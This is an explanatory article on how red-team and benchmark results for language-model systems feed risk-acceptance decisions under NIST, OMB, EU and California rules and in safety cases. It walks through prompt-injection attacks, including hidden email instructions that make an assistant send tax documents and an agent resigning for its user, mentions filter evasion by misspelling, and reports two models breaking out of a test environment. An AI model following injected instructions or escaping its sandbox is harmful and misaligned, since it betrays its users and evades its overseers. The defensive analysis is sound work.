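# From security test results to risk acceptance decisions for large language model systems

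## What a security test reports and what a risk decision needs

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a passage continues. Companies build these models into chatbots, search tools and agents, which are systems where the model's output triggers actions such as sending a message or changing a file. The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and an organisation that uses it in a product or workplace is a deployer. These are often different companies. Both run security tests before they let people use a system, then have to decide whether to release, restrict, repair or withhold it. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by a person with authority, to go ahead despite a stated risk that remains.

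A security test result describes how one system responded to attack during a particular week or month, but people deciding whether to accept the risk need to consider what might happen to the organisation, and to the people it serves, for as long as the system runs.

### Three kinds of test

A red team is a group of people, or a set of automated tools, that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gives the example of a social media platform that wants to add a chatbot which children are likely to use. The red team studies past incidents and writes prompts meant to draw pornographic material out of the chatbot. It may discover that deliberate misspellings get past the content filter. The platform receives a list of findings, which are documented weaknesses or behaviours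 that a test has shown in the system. Because the red team fitted its attacks to this one chatbot, the results are hard to compare with those of other red teams. The length of the list can also mislead, because many findings may be the same attack repeated, as Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed prompts and usually grades the answers automatically. Ofcom describes an early one from the industry group ML Commons, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. A second model grades the answers, and each tested model receives an overall score and a score for each category. Fixed prompts make models easy to compare, but the score covers only the prompts on the list, which is harder to update than a red team's plan of attack.

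In a penetration test, a practice older than language models, testers with the owner's permission try to break into a working system by any route an intruder might take. Suppose an insurer hires testers to examine a chatbot that answers questions about claims. They ask it for another customer's claim and get it, because the chatbot's database account can read every file. They would report the steps they took, rate the severity and recommend restricting the account's access. The most important flaw here is in the database permissions, which a benchmark of the model would not have tested.

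### The email assistant

A hypothetical accounting firm gives its staff an assistant built on another company's model. The assistant reads an employee's incoming email, summarises it, drafts replies and can send messages from the employee's account. It can also search older email for anything it needs to write a reply. The firm has to choose whether the employee must approve each message before the assistant sends it.

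Before launch, the firm asks a red team to test for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, against its user's interest. The testers play an outsider who has no password or access to the assistant and can only email the employee. One of their emails looks like a routine invoice query but contains an instruction, in text the employee is unlikely to notice, to find recent tax documents and send them to an outside address. When the employee later asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail, it reads the planted email with the rest and sends the documents.

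OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a very similar hypothetical scenario for an agent that works inside a web browser. It also reports actual results from an automated attacker that OpenAI had trained, which could draft an injection, run it against a simulation of the agent, read a trace of the agent's reasoning and try again. One of its attacks was an email directing the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

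### From a finding to a risk

The accountants now know that the attack can work, but not whether anyone will try it, how often, or what it would cost them.

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats this gap as a general feature of security flaws. A vulnerability does no harm until there is a threat to exploit it. The guide therefore asks organisations to describe each risk as a scenario, with a source of threat, an event, a vulnerability, the assets affected and the harm that results. If a manager is "worried about floods", for example, analysts need a specific scenario to assess, such as a hurricane whose storm surge floods the data centre, ruins the file servers and halts business.

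In one possible scenario for the accountants, a fraudster who wants tax records for identity theft emails accountancy firms during filing season. A firm's assistant follows the hidden instruction in the email, and clients' tax returns leave the firm. The clients then suffer fraud and take their business elsewhere. The red team's finding covers only the middle steps of this scenario. The rest requires other evidence, such as past incidents at similar firms, an inventory of what is in the mailboxes, and some idea of how clients would react.

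The attacker's skill and access matter too. OpenAI's automated attacker could read reasoning traces that the company does not show to outsiders, so a real fraudster might struggle to discover the same attack. (A fraudster who got hold of the finished email would need none of that.)

Splitting the attack into stages helps identify what else stands in the way. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) does this for a hospital assistant, separating preconditions, execution and impact. In one example, an attacker who wants health records must gain control of what reaches the model, by posing as a user or intercepting traffic, before injecting a prompt. The paper sorts controls by the same stages. Stronger login checks make the precondition harder to meet, guardrails on prompts make the execution harder, and narrower access to data limits the damage. The email assistant looks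 more exposed than the hospital assistant because its precondition is very easy to meet, since anybody can write to a mailbox.

NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) combines the answers into one quantity, risk exposure, which is the total loss if the event occurs multiplied by its probability. Suppose the firm puts the chance of a leak at 5 per cent a year and the loss at £400,000. Its exposure is then £20,000 a year. If it cuts the assistant off from older mail, an attacker could get at most a few recent messages, a loss of perhaps £10,000. The exposure falls to £500 a year, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

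The 5 per cent is the uncertain number. It is not the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal, because that rate leaves out the chance that anyone attempts the attack. Impact is often easier to estimate, and leaving it out is worse than estimating it badly. NIST repeats a warning from Open FAIR, an industry standard, that a risk equation without impact is meaningless to decision-makers.

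### One model, many risks

Nobody had changed the model in the £500 version of the assistant. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) bases its account of risk on this point. It describes a deployment by six elements, written (M, C, D, T, A, H), and argues that risk is a property of their combination.

M is the model. C is the context, the process that assembles the prompt. In the accountants' system, it combines the firm's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of the emails. D is the data the system can reach, here the mailbox and its archive. T is the tools, such as search and send. A is the authority the system holds when it uses those tools. The assistant has considerable authority because it can write to any address under an employee's name. H is human oversight and incident response, including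 who approves a message, who can switch the assistant off, and whether anyone could trace what it did.

Without the send function in T, the assistant can only summarise. An outsider can still trick it into writing a misleading summary, which might matter a good deal if the employee acts on it, but the assistant can't send the tax documents to anyone. If T is unchanged but A is restricted to addresses inside the firm, the same injection produces an odd internal email.

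In their survey, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang typically rate a public chatbot without tools as medium priority and an email, calendar or browser agent as high priority. Risk is generally most urgent, they find, where untrusted content, private data and external actions meet. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. They hold that a jailbreak against an isolated chatbot may matter less than an injection against an agent with access to company documents, even if the injection works less often. They based these ratings on their judgement of the literature, not on counts of losses, and they tell readers to adjust the ratings to the case.

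The survey also proposes a priority score, R = f(E, F, I, D, O). E is exposure, which here, unlike in NIST's usage, means how many users, documents and channels can reach the system. F is how feasible the attack is, I is its impact, D is the maturity of the defences, and O is observability, or whether the organisation could reconstruct events afterwards. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang do not specify f, so the score works as a checklist, and two careful people could fill it in identically and still rank their risks differently.

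The six elements are split awkwardly between developer and deployer. The developer can test M at length and publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a model on its tests, safeguards and known risks. But the other five elements depend mostly on the deployer. The accountants can learn from a system card how the model tends to behave under attack, but the card won't list the mail permissions in their own deployment.

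### Avoid, reduce, transfer, accept

Once a risk's likelihood and impact have been estimated, someone has to decide how to respond. *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2022), the original edition of the NIST guide, lists four responses.

Avoiding a risk means giving up the activity that creates it, so the firm launches the assistant without the send function or does without the assistant. Reducing it, which Quinn and colleagues call "mitigating", means lowering the likelihood or the harm, for instance by having employees approve each message. Transferring it means sharing the consequences with another party, typically an insurer, although an insurer cannot take over the loss of clients' trust. Accepting it means carrying on within agreed limits and monitoring the risk. Most versions of NIST's *risk response* glossary entry list five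 options because they count sharing separately from transferring. Responses can also be combined, and Quinn and colleagues give the example of a driver who wears a seat belt and buys insurance.

Unless an organisation avoids a risk entirely, some of it remains after security measures are in place, which NIST calls *residual risk*. Whether the residual risk is small enough depends on the organisation's risk appetite, the amount and type of risk it is willing to take to meet its objectives. Senior leaders set the appetite in broad terms, and managers turn it into narrower statements of risk tolerance. In NIST's example, leaders want an email service that works for the large majority of the day, and the matching tolerance is no interruption of more than five minutes in core hours. The accounting firm's leaders might accept the use of AI for routine correspondence as long as client confidentiality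 is protected. Managers could turn that into a rule that no client document leaves the firm without an employee's approval, and a tester can check whether the assistant follows it.

When an organisation cannot supply a safeguard that a policy requires, it may offer a compensating control, a substitute that must give equivalent or comparable protection under NIST's *compensating controls* entry. NIST's definition covers substitutes for items in its standard sets of controls, but the idea extends naturally to a measure used in place of a repair. For example, if the accountants' policy forbids launching with a serious known flaw that nobody can remove, the security team might propose blocking all mail from the assistant to outside addresses.

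The choice among these options belongs to the risk owner, the person whom the organisation has authorised to decide and who, in NIST's description, owns the loss if the scenario occurs. At the accountancy firm, the risk owner is more plausibly the partner responsible for client work than the red team or the software supplier.

### Why prompt injection leaves something to accept

With ordinary software, reducing a risk can come close to removing it. The standard example is SQL injection, an attack that exploits SQL, a language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a query, a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. Programmers fix this with a parameterised query, which sets the form of the query in advance and passes the visitor's text separately as a value. The database then does not treat that text as a command, however the attacker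 words it. A tester who repeats the old attack and sees it fail has good reason to think that its variants will fail at the same spot.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no equivalent. A model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of tokens, the words and word fragments it works with, and predicts the next token. It has no separate channel for data. Developers can filter suspicious text, label untrusted content, or train the model to give priority to its real instructions. These methods all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one, and attackers have endless ways to rephrase.

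A retest is therefore weaker evidence of security when the system has been trained on the attacks used in the test. OpenAI trained its browser agent against the attacks it had discovered and shipped the new version to all users. If the resignation email now fails, that is good evidence that the agent resists that email and close variants, but weaker evidence that it would resist an injection nobody has written yet. More training of this kind does not always help. Zorz reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. OpenAI considers prompt injection, like online scams, unlikely ever to be fully "solved". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar verdict from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, in June 2026.

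Limiting the harm is easier than preventing the confusion. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang prefer controls outside the model that do not depend on its judgement. For example, before the model can send a file, ordinary code checks whether the address is on a permitted list. David C passes on a stricter rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that while a model is processing text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. Under this rule, the accountants' assistant would lose access to the client archive and the send function whenever it opened a stranger's email. The tax document attack would fail, but the assistant would also be unable to answer a new client by itself, which is a good part of what the firm wanted it for.

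That trade is why some risk nearly always remains. The firm can close off this attack by giving up a function, or keep the function and make the attack rarer and less damaging. David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model. A firm that launches anyway has accepted that risk, even if nobody there decided to. Quinn and colleagues exclude "ignore" from the possible responses because ignoring a risk amounts to accepting it passively. They write that many security incidents became notorious because senior leaders did not know what risks managers below them had been accepting.

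## What laws, standards and company frameworks require before a risk is accepted

The partners of a private accounting firm can accept almost any risk from an email assistant, as long as their clients and insurer tolerate it and data protection law allows it. A US federal agency has less freedom, as do the companies that train the most advanced models, at least if they want to sell them in Europe or California. Both must gather particular kinds of evidence before going ahead and write down why they think the remaining risk is acceptable. However, hardly any of the rules set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

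### How a federal agency authorises a system

A federal benefits agency that wanted to install the accountants' email assistant would first have to authorise it as an information system, under the process in NIST Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2. The agency would choose suitable security and privacy controls, such as limits on access rights, from a companion catalogue, SP 800-53. It would write them into a security plan and put them in place, and an assessor would then check whether they work.

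A red team's finding would enter the process through the assessor's report. If the assessor repeats the attack on the accounting firm and the assistant sends a claimant's file to a stranger, the report has to record the deficiency and recommend a correction. The system owner, the official in charge of the assistant, may make quick repairs immediately, such as blocking outside addresses. The assessor then retests that control and updates the report, but leaves the original result in it. An owner who thinks a finding is wrong can attach a rebuttal but can't edit the finding.

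The owner lists the deficiencies that still need repair in a *plan of action and milestones*, with the resources and completion date for each repair. The plan need not include a deficiency that the authorising official, the senior manager who will make the decision, accepts as residual risk. Prompt injection fits this arrangement badly because nobody can promise a date by which a model will stop confusing instructions with data, so an honest owner has to ask for acceptance. The flaw then stays in the assessment report but drops off the list of repairs, and it receives only the general monitoring that every authorised system gets. The owner could reduce this problem by scheduling narrower measures, such as cutting the assistant off from old case files by March.

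The authorising official receives a package that, according to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), contains an executive summary, the security and privacy plan, the assessment reports and the plan of action. If the system handles personal information, the agency's privacy official reviews the package first. The authorising official then analyses the risk, chooses a response to it, approves or denies the authorisation, and reports the decision and any significant vulnerabilities to other officials. At CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, the chief information officer is the authorising official.

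To approve the assistant, the official must decide that the risk is acceptable, judging potential harm to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation against the agency's own risk tolerance. NIST sets no numerical threshold. An official who finds the evidence insufficient can deny authorisation, and the assistant then doesn't go into service. Approval also has to be maintained. The software company Rise8 distinguishes an initial authorisation, which is based on a complete review from scratch, from the ongoing authorisations and reauthorisations that may follow.

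### Controls for AI that NIST has not finished

NIST wrote most of the SP 800-53 catalogue with ordinary software in mind. Its control on input validation is hard to apply to language models. A web form can reject anything in the date field that isn't a date, but an email assistant has to process whatever people write. The control on access rights applies much better, since a database can refuse a program's request for a file it may not have, whatever the reason for the request.

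NIST is preparing control overlays for AI to help agencies choose controls. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay is a ready-made set of controls and guidance, adapted from the general catalogue to one type of system. NIST plans five overlays, one each for predictive models, assistants built on generative models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers.

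None of NIST's planned overlays exists yet, even as a full public draft. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, meaning models that score or classify, so it's of limited use to the benefits agency. NIST renamed the project to follow an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The page's new title dates from 20 October. The planned overlays still cover the same five uses.

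For now, an official authorising an email assistant must adapt the general controls without an official example to compare against, so two agencies could reasonably arrive at different sets of controls.

### High-impact AI and the signature

Authorisation covers the security of an information system. A federal agency may also need to accept the risk of using AI for a particular purpose, under rules from OMB, the White House budget office. OMB keeps this decision separate from system authorisation, so the outcome of one does not settle the other. The rules are in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, which replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10.

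The memorandum's stricter rules apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. The benefits agency's assistant probably does not meet this definition while it drafts routine replies. It probably would if it started recommending which claims to refuse, and having a caseworker approve each recommendation would not by itself change that.

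The evidence an agency must produce therefore depends largely on how it classifies its AI. OMB presumes that certain purposes are high-impact, including screening before federal employment. But in August 2026 OPM, the government's personnel office, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably does not fall into the category needing closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions can be reconciled if the hiring decision rests mainly on something other than the AI's output. However, it is hard to tell from a description of the software how much a hiring manager relies on its ranking, and an agency that underestimates this reliance avoids having to produce most of the evidence described next.

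For high-impact uses, the agency must test before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. Often a vendor runs the model and the agency has no access to it, in which case OMB allows the agency to query the service and observe the answers, or to give the vendor test data and get results back. The second method provides weaker evidence because the vendor sees the questions and runs the test. OMB also lists deliberate manipulation of AI as a source of risk, but it does not specifically require agencies to attack their own systems before deployment. An agency could test the benefits assistant on thousands of ordinary emails but no hostile ones, and still argue that it had done its pre-deployment testing.

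The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development looks for gaps, and the person accepting the risk sees the reviewer's comments before signing. The reviewer has no veto, but the comments make it hard for the signer to claim later that nobody had raised the problem.

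OMB sets no passing score for any of this, but an agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use that doesn't comply with the minimum practices. Agencies had a year from the memorandum's issue to document compliance. The Federation of American Scientists reports that agencies and vendors have trouble working out at what stage of a purchase the assessments should happen.

### Pilots and waivers

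Agencies can lawfully avoid the minimum practices in two ways, one of which is to run a pilot of limited scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must certify the pilot, people should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the practices still apply where practicable.

The other is a waiver, which the chief AI officer may grant from a requirement for a specific application after determining in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* identifies the explicit duty to disclose waivers as new, while the waiver process itself comes from the earlier memorandum.

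A waiver is in effect a second kind of risk acceptance, in which an official accepts the absence of evidence or protection that the rules would otherwise require. Its soundness depends on its conditions, which is why a change at the Department of Homeland Security drew criticism in October 2026. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the department's revised directive lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including the bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argued that a rule with an "off switch" is not a rule, and objected that there was no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

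The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. For waivers of the minimum practices in M-25-21, OMB's requirements for yearly certification and public summaries should therefore apply. But some of the department's prohibitions, such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance, are its own rules, and it is unclear whether OMB's waiver conditions cover them. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, doubted that the consistency requirement would restrain an officer determined to write a justification.

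### The European decision to proceed

The EU's AI Act sets different rules for developers of the most capable models, who must assess and mitigate systemic risks, roughly meaning large-scale harms that come with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Because the Act leaves open how developers should comply, the European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers systemic risk.

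Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies have an incentive to do so. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support in 2025. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance in another way.

Commitment 4 of the chapter covers the decision to accept risk. The developer must define measurable risk tiers, which are levels of increasing danger described mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must also explain how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this method ensures that the risks are acceptable.

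The Code also requires the developer to add a safety margin. Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a dangerous tier at 60 out of 100 laboratory problems solved, and its new model solves 52. The testers may not have drawn out the model's best performance, users may attach better tools later, and somebody may find a way round the filters. If earlier models gained about ten points in the months after release, a ten-point margin would place the new model in the dangerous tier today. The Code lists these uncertainties and requires a margin "appropriate" to them, but it gives no size or formula.

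A signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or it can foresee that they soon will be, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

The evidence must include an estimate of the probability and severity of each harm. Developers draw on tests of the model, scenarios of how harm could occur, and outside information such as incident databases. They may express the estimate in words, such as "moderate" or a matrix entry that combines an unlikely event with a high impact. The Code also gives an example with ranges of percentages and euros.

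All this goes into a Model Report, which the EU's AI Office normally receives by the time the model reaches the market. The report compares the risk with and without safeguards, and includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples are useful because a regulator can't tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks a skill or misread the instructions and never attempted the task. If no independent evaluator took part, the developer has to justify that too.

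When justifying its decision to go ahead, the developer must name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a company might release a model partly because the model cannot run programs. If the company later gives it a tool for running them, that reason no longer applies, and the company must finish a new assessment before the change reaches users. Serious incidents and better test methods can also require an update. For its most capable models, a company must send the AI Office an updated report every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

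The chapter binds developers and covers models rather than finished products, but a developer must also consider the systems it can foresee its model being used in.

### What the EU can do about missing evidence

These duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since that date, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to correct its conduct, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model. The penalties come from the Act, so a company that never signed the Code can also face them.

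The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and mitigate it. Mätzler takes the requests as a sign that the office expects providers to have their documents ready.

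Checking those documents takes expert staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the enforcement powers began. A year earlier, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The office also depends on developers for much of what it knows. Gao reports that after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face, European Parliament member Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

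### One framework for California and Europe

California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework must explain the developer's thresholds, which the law does not set. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

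OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 serves as both the framework that California requires and the public summary that goes with the EU Code.

OpenAI defines the risks it covers as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm. These include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The figures follow the Californian statute, which also counts serious injuries towards the 50. They set how severe an accident must be to count, but not how likely it may be before OpenAI must hold a model back. By NIST's measure of exposure, a $1 billion accident with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year amounts to $10 million a year, while one with a one-in-a-million chance amounts to $1,000 a year. The definition does not specify whether either exposure is acceptable.

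The tiers are meant to help with that. OpenAI has written three for each of these categories:

| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Equals public resources, or gives material help with known attack methods | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
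| Biological and chemical threats | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production cycle without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes multi-step tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow tests | Matches an expert on long tasks and reliably evades detection in various evaluations | Surpasses top experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion |

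OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It describes no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than tests before it. That may well be right, since influence campaigns depend on audiences and accounts that a laboratory test lacks. But the EU Code requires tiers for four risks, including harmful manipulation, and allows other criteria only for other risks. OpenAI's public version lacks tiers for harmful manipulation, though the fuller version it must give the AI Office may include them.

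### A test score as a lower bound

OpenAI's framework treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound on what a model may do in actual use. The result depends on the instructions, tools and time the tester gives the model. Someone else may later get more out of the same model with better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its work.

This makes success stronger evidence than failure. A model that builds a working exploit in a fair test has shown that it can, but a model that fails may only have needed a better set-up. Failure therefore supports a claim of safety only to the extent that the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed. OpenAI says that in some cases it could not rule out that a model had reached a new threshold, and treated the model as having crossed it without direct evidence. Treating doubtful cases this way provides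 a safety margin.

The routine tests before deployment measure *proxies*, tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability because nobody can test that ability directly. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule this out. A high score leads to further assessment by human red teams and outside experts, and to more expensive studies, because it does not prove that the model has reached the threshold. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

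If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". If the risk is within those levels, allowing for safety margins, the company may deploy the model and must document why the risk is acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification may fail. This documentation requirement closely matches the EU's and asks for more than most risk registers contain. The accounting firm could do the same with little effort by noting that its acceptance lapses if anyone gives the assistant access to the payroll system.

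### Older standards for the same decision

OpenAI names ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards behind its approach. The standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. The organisation must set its own risk criteria, assess the risks and the effects on people, and have management approve the plan for treating the risks and accept those that remain. Certification is evidence that a company makes these decisions in an orderly way, but it is little evidence of whether a particular assistant will send private data, such as tax returns, to a stranger.

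US bank supervisors put more weight on disagreement in their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7. They wanted people independent of a model's developers to validate it, and they asked for "effective challenge" from reviewers with the expertise and standing to get changes made. OMB's independent reviewer has a similar role but less power. Banks can also compare a credit model's forecasts with the loans that went bad, usually thousands of them. AI developers mostly lack this advantage, because nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused with the help of language models.

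### Who decides what "acceptable" means

Critics can argue that these frameworks are nearly circular. A developer may release a model if the risk is acceptable, and the risk is acceptable if it falls within levels the developer has judged acceptable. "Sufficiently minimize" has the same problem, because it sets no standard for what is sufficient. Two companies could obtain identical test results and make opposite release decisions while each following its own framework. CSET observes that the Code lets providers determine the acceptable level of risk themselves, and that commercial interests could easily make them less cautious.

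CSET also gives a partial answer. The developer must define its tiers in advance, so it can't quietly raise its tolerance when a profitable model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. This constraint is real but loose, because OpenAI can amend its framework. It promises to publish the changes, and the reasons for material ones, within 30 days after the update. The public would see an amendment that suited a coming release, but possibly only after the release. Knowing that a model has reached Tier 2 also doesn't settle whether its safeguards are good enough for that tier, which is usually what people will dispute.

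California's financial penalty for companies that break their own frameworks may even encourage vagueness, because it gives their lawyers a reason to prefer "appropriate safeguards" to a specific promise that a test could show was broken.

The counterargument is that a fixed numerical limit would be worse, because nobody could honestly calculate whether a model met it. If a law banned any model with more than a one in 10,000 chance per attempt of helping an attacker past its safeguards, a developer would need about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes to show compliance with 95 per cent confidence. Those attempts would also have to resemble those of real attackers, who adapt. To turn that rate into a yearly chance of 50 deaths, the developer would have to guess how many people would try, how skilled they are and what else might stop them. A company required to stay below a legal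 limit could choose assumptions that gave a low enough figure. Aircraft designers do work to numerical targets for catastrophic failures, but they can measure how often many of the parts fail.

This reply is convincing against a single legal limit on the probability of catastrophe, but much less so against numbers in general. OpenAI already sets the test scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but its public framework doesn't give them. If OpenAI published the scores, or at least gave them to a regulator before testing started, it would be bound by them without having to claim that it knows the probability of catastrophe. Some tests would have to stay secret so that nobody trains models on them. The EU could also set a minimum safety margin for tests that have a history of underestimating what models can do.

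Rough probabilities are useful, provided that nobody mistakes them for measurements. Anyone who releases a model that could contribute to 50 deaths has judged the chance to be low enough, whether or not they wrote down a figure. A sceptical colleague can dispute a range such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 a year", given with reasons, more easily than a rating of "moderate". The Code permits such ranges but does not require them. If the AI Office wants to contest a developer's decision to proceed, it may have to argue that a safety margin was not "appropriate", with no figure in the Code to support it.

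## Theory: risk models and safety cases that link tests to decisions

A developer that follows its own framework or the EU's Code still has to judge from test results whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a red team takes three weeks to get a chatbot to explain how to attack a water company's control system. How much protection this delay provides depends on who wants the explanation, how long they would keep trying, and how much they could have learned without the chatbot.

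Researchers have proposed several ways to fill in these missing steps. One is to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for a hypothetical AI assistant, from red teaming to the decision to release.

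Their assistant would, without safeguards, give real help to someone trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore has to argue that its safeguards reduce the risk enough, because it can't argue that the model is too weak to matter. It must show that the assistant does not increase the expected harm from a class of risks by more than a threshold, T, which it might express in deaths or money per year. Clymer and colleagues don't propose a value for T. They assume that the developer can turn the qualitative risk levels in its own framework into numbers, which is a large assumption given how few numbers those frameworks contain.

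### Time spent against requests fulfilled

The attacker in this safety case is a novice who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on an attempt. Experts write harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Red team members then try to get the answers from the assistant with its safeguards in place. They may rephrase a request, split it into harmless-looking parts, or start with the request that looks easiest. Each answer receives a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the assistant's answer would be without safeguards).

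The result for each tester is a curve that relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. This curve carries more information than an attack success rate. Two testers might each get 20 answers in four weeks, one at a steady five a week and the other all on the last afternoon. The second curve suggests that the tester found a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any request. If that tester had posted the trick online, others could have used it without spending four weeks finding one themselves.

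Clymer and colleagues measure account bans separately, because repeatedly banning testers would reveal more about how they open new accounts than about how well the filters work. In the main test, the system only tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks. Experts then adjust it for illegal methods that real attackers might use but testers can't try. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

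All this depends on testers who want to break the safeguards. The hypothetical developer pays contractors a bonus when they succeed and drops those who perform much worse than the rest. The contractors hold no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the assistant to pass.

### From weeks to expected harm

The next step converts the curve into harm, using what Clymer and colleagues call an *uplift model*. Let a be the number of attempts expected in a year and D the damage from each success. Let f(t) describe how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the probability that an attacker who spends time t succeeds. The expected yearly harm is then

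R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

with the integral taken over all possible lengths of attempt. In other words, the model averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage.

The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. Only p changes between them. Experts estimate p_none, the chance of success without the assistant, and use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate p_pre, the chance with an unprotected one. (The paper prints p_pre in its formula for the world without the assistant, apparently by mistake, since its own definitions call for p_none.) The red team's curve then gives p_post, the chance with safeguards:

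p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests fulfilled, Q is the number of requests an attacker would make per week without safeguards, and E(r) is the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. The equation means that an attacker who has had r requests answered has made as much progress as one with an unprotected assistant but has taken E(r) longer, by which time some attackers will have given up.

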